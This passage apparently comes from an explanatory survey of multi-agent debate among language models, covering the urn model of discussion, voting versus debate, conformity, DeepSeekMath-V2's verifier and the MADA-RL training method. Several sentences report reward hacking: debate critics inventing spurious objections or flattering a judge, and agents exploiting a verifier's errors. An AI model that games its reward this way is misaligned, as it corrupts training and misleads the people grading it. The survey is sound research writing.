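The same thing happens with any numbers. If an urn holds A balls, a share p of them for the right answer, and the agent hears N answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is

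(Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular discussion may move towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average, however many rounds there are.

Voting raises accuracy in this model. A vote among the three agents' first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote among nine independent answers is right 73.3% of the time. If the three agents instead use the other six generations for two rounds of discussion and then vote, they are right 64.4% of the time. Discussion makes the vote slightly less useful because agents that have seen the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

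In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

### When that argument fails

The urn model leaves out the agents' reasoning. In the model, an agent only counts answers, so it gives a careful proof the same weight as a guess. If agents can tell good reasoning from bad, right answers should move them more than wrong ones, and expected accuracy should rise.

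A competing theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) assumes something of this kind. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes it as modelling agents that infer an underlying concept from one another's responses. If one response in a round fits the true concept closely, expected correctness rises in the next round, and under further conditions the discussion can beat the initial vote. The two theorems don't contradict each other because they make different assumptions about how agents read responses, and experiments are needed to show which assumptions are more accurate.

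Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the content of what they hear. They took discussions in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, held those proposals fixed, and changed only what one agent heard next. Three messages supporting the right answer raised the agent's accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. The agent might only have been following whatever it heard repeatedly, so in a second test the researchers compared correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with every mention of the answer removed. The correct reasoning made both models lean more towards the right answer than the incorrect reasoning did, on both sets of questions. This shows that agents do respond to content, contrary to the urn model.

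Ferreira and colleagues found the same tendency in their transcripts. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, then stayed level through the fifth round.

A discussion can raise expected accuracy and still be a poor use of computation. It improves on the three initial answers, but so does generating six more answers and taking a vote over all nine.

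#### Counting gains and losses

Zhao and colleagues divide questions into three groups to show where a gain over the initial vote can come from. The vote may already be right. It may be wrong although a minority of agents has the right answer. Or nobody may have it. Their formula is

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where only a minority of the models is right, and R is the fraction of these that the models get right after discussion. M is the share where no model is right, and I is the fraction of these that they get right after discussion. V is the share where the vote was right, and L is the fraction of these that they get wrong after discussion.

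The figures below are invented, for a group of agents that answers 100 questions.

| Before the discussion | Questions | What the discussion does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority is right | 12 | Recovers half | +6 |
| Nobody is right | 18 | Solves one | +1 |
| The vote is right | 70 | Spoils 5% | −3.5 |

The net gain is 3.5 questions, and it would vanish if the discussion turned 10% of the right votes wrong instead of 5%. Most questions are in the last row, so losing a small share of them can outweigh correcting a large share of the others. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports this kind of cancellation, in which debate's many wins and losses left it with a very small average advantage over voting.

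One response is to hold a discussion only where it will help, but *Statistical Scouting* could identify questions on which a discussion was safe and not those on which it was useful. Its selection method used only the answers from a three-way vote. A method that also used the reasoning behind them might do better.

### Conformity and lost answers

Agents can spoil a right answer by giving in to the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied teams of identical models with seven or eight billion parameters and separated three ways in which a discussion goes wrong:

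- Agents adopt the majority's answer uncritically. In the worst configuration, they did so 85.5% of the time.
- Other agents' reasoning unsettles an agent that was right. The highest rate was 70.0%.
- The final vote discards a right answer that some agent had given. At worst, this opened a gap of 32.3 percentage points between the questions that some agent had answered correctly and those the team got right.

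These are maximums, and the rates varied with the model. But in every configuration, agents that reviewed their own work alone were at least as accurate as agents that held discussions, and the discussions used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Agreement also removes the differing answers that a discussion needs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' teams, at least one of four agents initially had the right answer to 84.0% of 300 exam questions, while the team's vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions on which any agent had the right answer had fallen to the same 76.3%. The team had adopted some correct minority answers and abandoned others, leaving none for further discussion to recover.

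Choi and colleagues measured how much a discussion could gain if agents never gave up a right answer. They used the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for a plain vote. A developer can't do this in practice because it requires a perfect checker. They also tried rules that need no answer key, such as having an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority. After two rounds, the best of these rules brought the average to 76.3%, which is better than an ordinary discussion but slightly below a plain vote.

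A model that sounds persuaded may not have changed its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had teams of two or three newer models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. When prompted to seek common ground, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the team. When prompted to stress-test one another's positions, they reported it in 10% to 19%. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, the models ended with the option they had chosen at the start.

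These questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were right to keep their answers. It does show that the tone of a transcript is poor evidence of what the discussion changed. A developer should record each agent's answer after every round and count how many changes were improvements.

### Mixing different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting or discussion can help. Combining different models is the most common proposal for improving multi-agent debate. In a small 2023 test, ChatGPT alone solved 14 of 20 problems, Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17.

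But mixing models also improves a vote. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared discussions in 80 teams of three different models with votes over nine answers from the same three models. The discussions were right 88.4% of the time and the votes 89.4%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it appeared again on a second set of problems.

Weak teams sometimes did much better than their best member. In the clearest cases, teams scored 13.5 percentage points above their best member after discussion and 16.4 points above by voting without discussion. The benefit came from combining different models and didn't depend on discussion. Teams of five agents drawn from four models did about as well with discussion as with voting, though in one such arrangement discussion beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU.

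The urn model is consistent with this result. Choi and colleagues show that when every agent hears from all the others, the group's combined belief in the right answer stays the same on average, even if the agents begin with different beliefs. Using different models provides a better set of first answers, but discussing those answers helps only if the models also recognise good reasoning.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier way to create variety. When Ferreira and colleagues tried this with personas such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%, with smaller drops for stronger models. They first suspected that the characters were too different to understand each other. But teams with three nearly identical personas did even worse, so the drop seems to come from playing a persona at all.

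Another approach is to choose agents that are right about different questions. Zhao and colleagues made many variants of one model by slightly and randomly changing its weights, then picked four so that at least one of them answered correctly on as many practice questions as possible. Over five runs, these teams beat discussions among unmodified copies of the model by one to two points. Part of the gain again comes from better first answers, which could also improve a vote without discussion.

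### Building critique into the search for an answer

Voting requires answers that a program can count. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, and scientists can't settle a research question by taking the most common hypothesis. For work like this, attempts have to be chosen by critique or some other method, and the author can also use a critique to repair the attempt.

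#### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Shao et al., 2025), writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Its developers wanted to reward good reasoning as well as correct final answers, because a model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument and many theorems have no numerical answer to check.

They first trained a critic, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians gave each proof in a collection a grade of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier reads a proof, describes any problems and gives a grade, and it earns more reward the closer its grade is to the mathematicians'.

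This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws, like the critics in debate training that learned to make spurious objections. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before.

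The verifier then supplied the reward for training the model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for claiming a flawed proof was correct. This gave it an incentive to look for errors and fix them before submitting the proof.

For the hardest problems, the system writes many proofs, reviews each one many times, and revises the best ones to fix the problems the reviews found. It scored 118 out of 120 this way on the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult exam for undergraduates. Because the system used both critiques and a very large number of attempts, the score doesn't show how much the critiques added.

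Unlike the agents in a standard discussion, the verifier is trained to tell good reasoning from bad, which is the skill the urn model leaves out. It is also closer to a judge than to a debater. Nobody defends the proof after the critique, but the meta-verifier partly replaces the rebuttal that a judged debate would include.

#### Google's AI co-scientist

The AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues at Google presented in 2025, proposes research hypotheses. A scientist states a goal, and separate agents based on Gemini suggest hypotheses, review them, rank them and develop the best ones.

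The system ranks hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. The system compares highly ranked hypotheses through simulated scientific debates that last several turns, and lower-ranked ones through a single quick comparison. Another agent looks for recurring criticisms in the reviews and debates and passes them on so that later hypotheses can avoid the same faults.

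This combines a judged contest with problem solving. The verdicts determine which ideas receive more computation, and the criticisms help improve them. But a model judges the contest, so a hypothesis could get a high rating for being persuasive rather than true. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. The top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time.

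Only an experiment can firmly test an answer to an open research question. Laboratory work supported some of the system's suggestions, including existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. These results are evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but they don't show how much the tournament contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the tournament with other ways of ranking the same ideas using the same amount of compute.

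### Training models on group discussions

If untrained agents use one another's reasoning poorly, a developer can try to train them to use it better. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, did this with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They trained three copies as generators, which answer mathematics problems, and three as critics, which read the generators' answers and then write their own. Each critic's task is to give the right answer, not to attack the other agents.

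The reward comes from an answer key. A program checks whether a final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer, and a smaller part of the reward favours short correct solutions. For the critics, the researchers subtract a baseline that depends on how well the generators did. Leaving out the part for length, the training signal is

2 × (critic's score − generators' average score)

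The critic gets a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive signal makes the critic more likely to produce the same output again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Generators who are right | Signal if the critic is right | Signal if the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| All 3 | 0 | −2 |

The critic therefore gains most when it corrects a unanimous mistake and loses most when it abandons a unanimous right answer. In every row, though, the reward for being right is exactly two higher than the reward for being wrong, so the rows differ only by a baseline that doesn't depend on the critic's own output. Such a baseline mainly affects how noisy training is, and in the simplest algorithms of this type it doesn't change what the critic learns on average. That may be why accuracy was only 0.8 points lower with the algorithm's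 usual baseline, a gap small enough to be chance.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a team trained with MADA-RL averaged 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies that followed the same procedure. Before any discussion, the trained generators averaged 36.7% and the untrained model 36.1%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the critics in deployment too, whereas a developer who uses judged debate can drop the critic after training.

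Each question requires six model calls and about 34,000 tokens. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the system with voting that uses the same amount of compute. Their accuracy figures are averages over individual agents, so even the trained team's five-point gain from discussion doesn't show that discussion beats voting. Models that other researchers had trained on much more data scored higher in the same procedure, up to 44.3%.

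MADA-RL differs from the Google DeepMind experiments mainly in the source of the reward. In those experiments, a judge's votes determined the rewards for the proposer and critic, whereas MADA-RL uses a program that checks only the final answer and the length. A MADA-RL critic therefore can't raise its reward by flattering a judge, inventing an error or writing in capitals, and it has no incentive to object to a correct answer.

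This protection is available only for problems with known answers. According to Pulici and colleagues, other teams have trained on discussions in different ways. Subramaniam and colleagues (2025) used them to produce examples for a model to imitate, while Park and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents with a trained verifier's scores in a method called MAPoRL. A verifier can grade work that has no answer key, but it can be wrong, and agents trained against it may learn to exploit its errors as they would a judge's.
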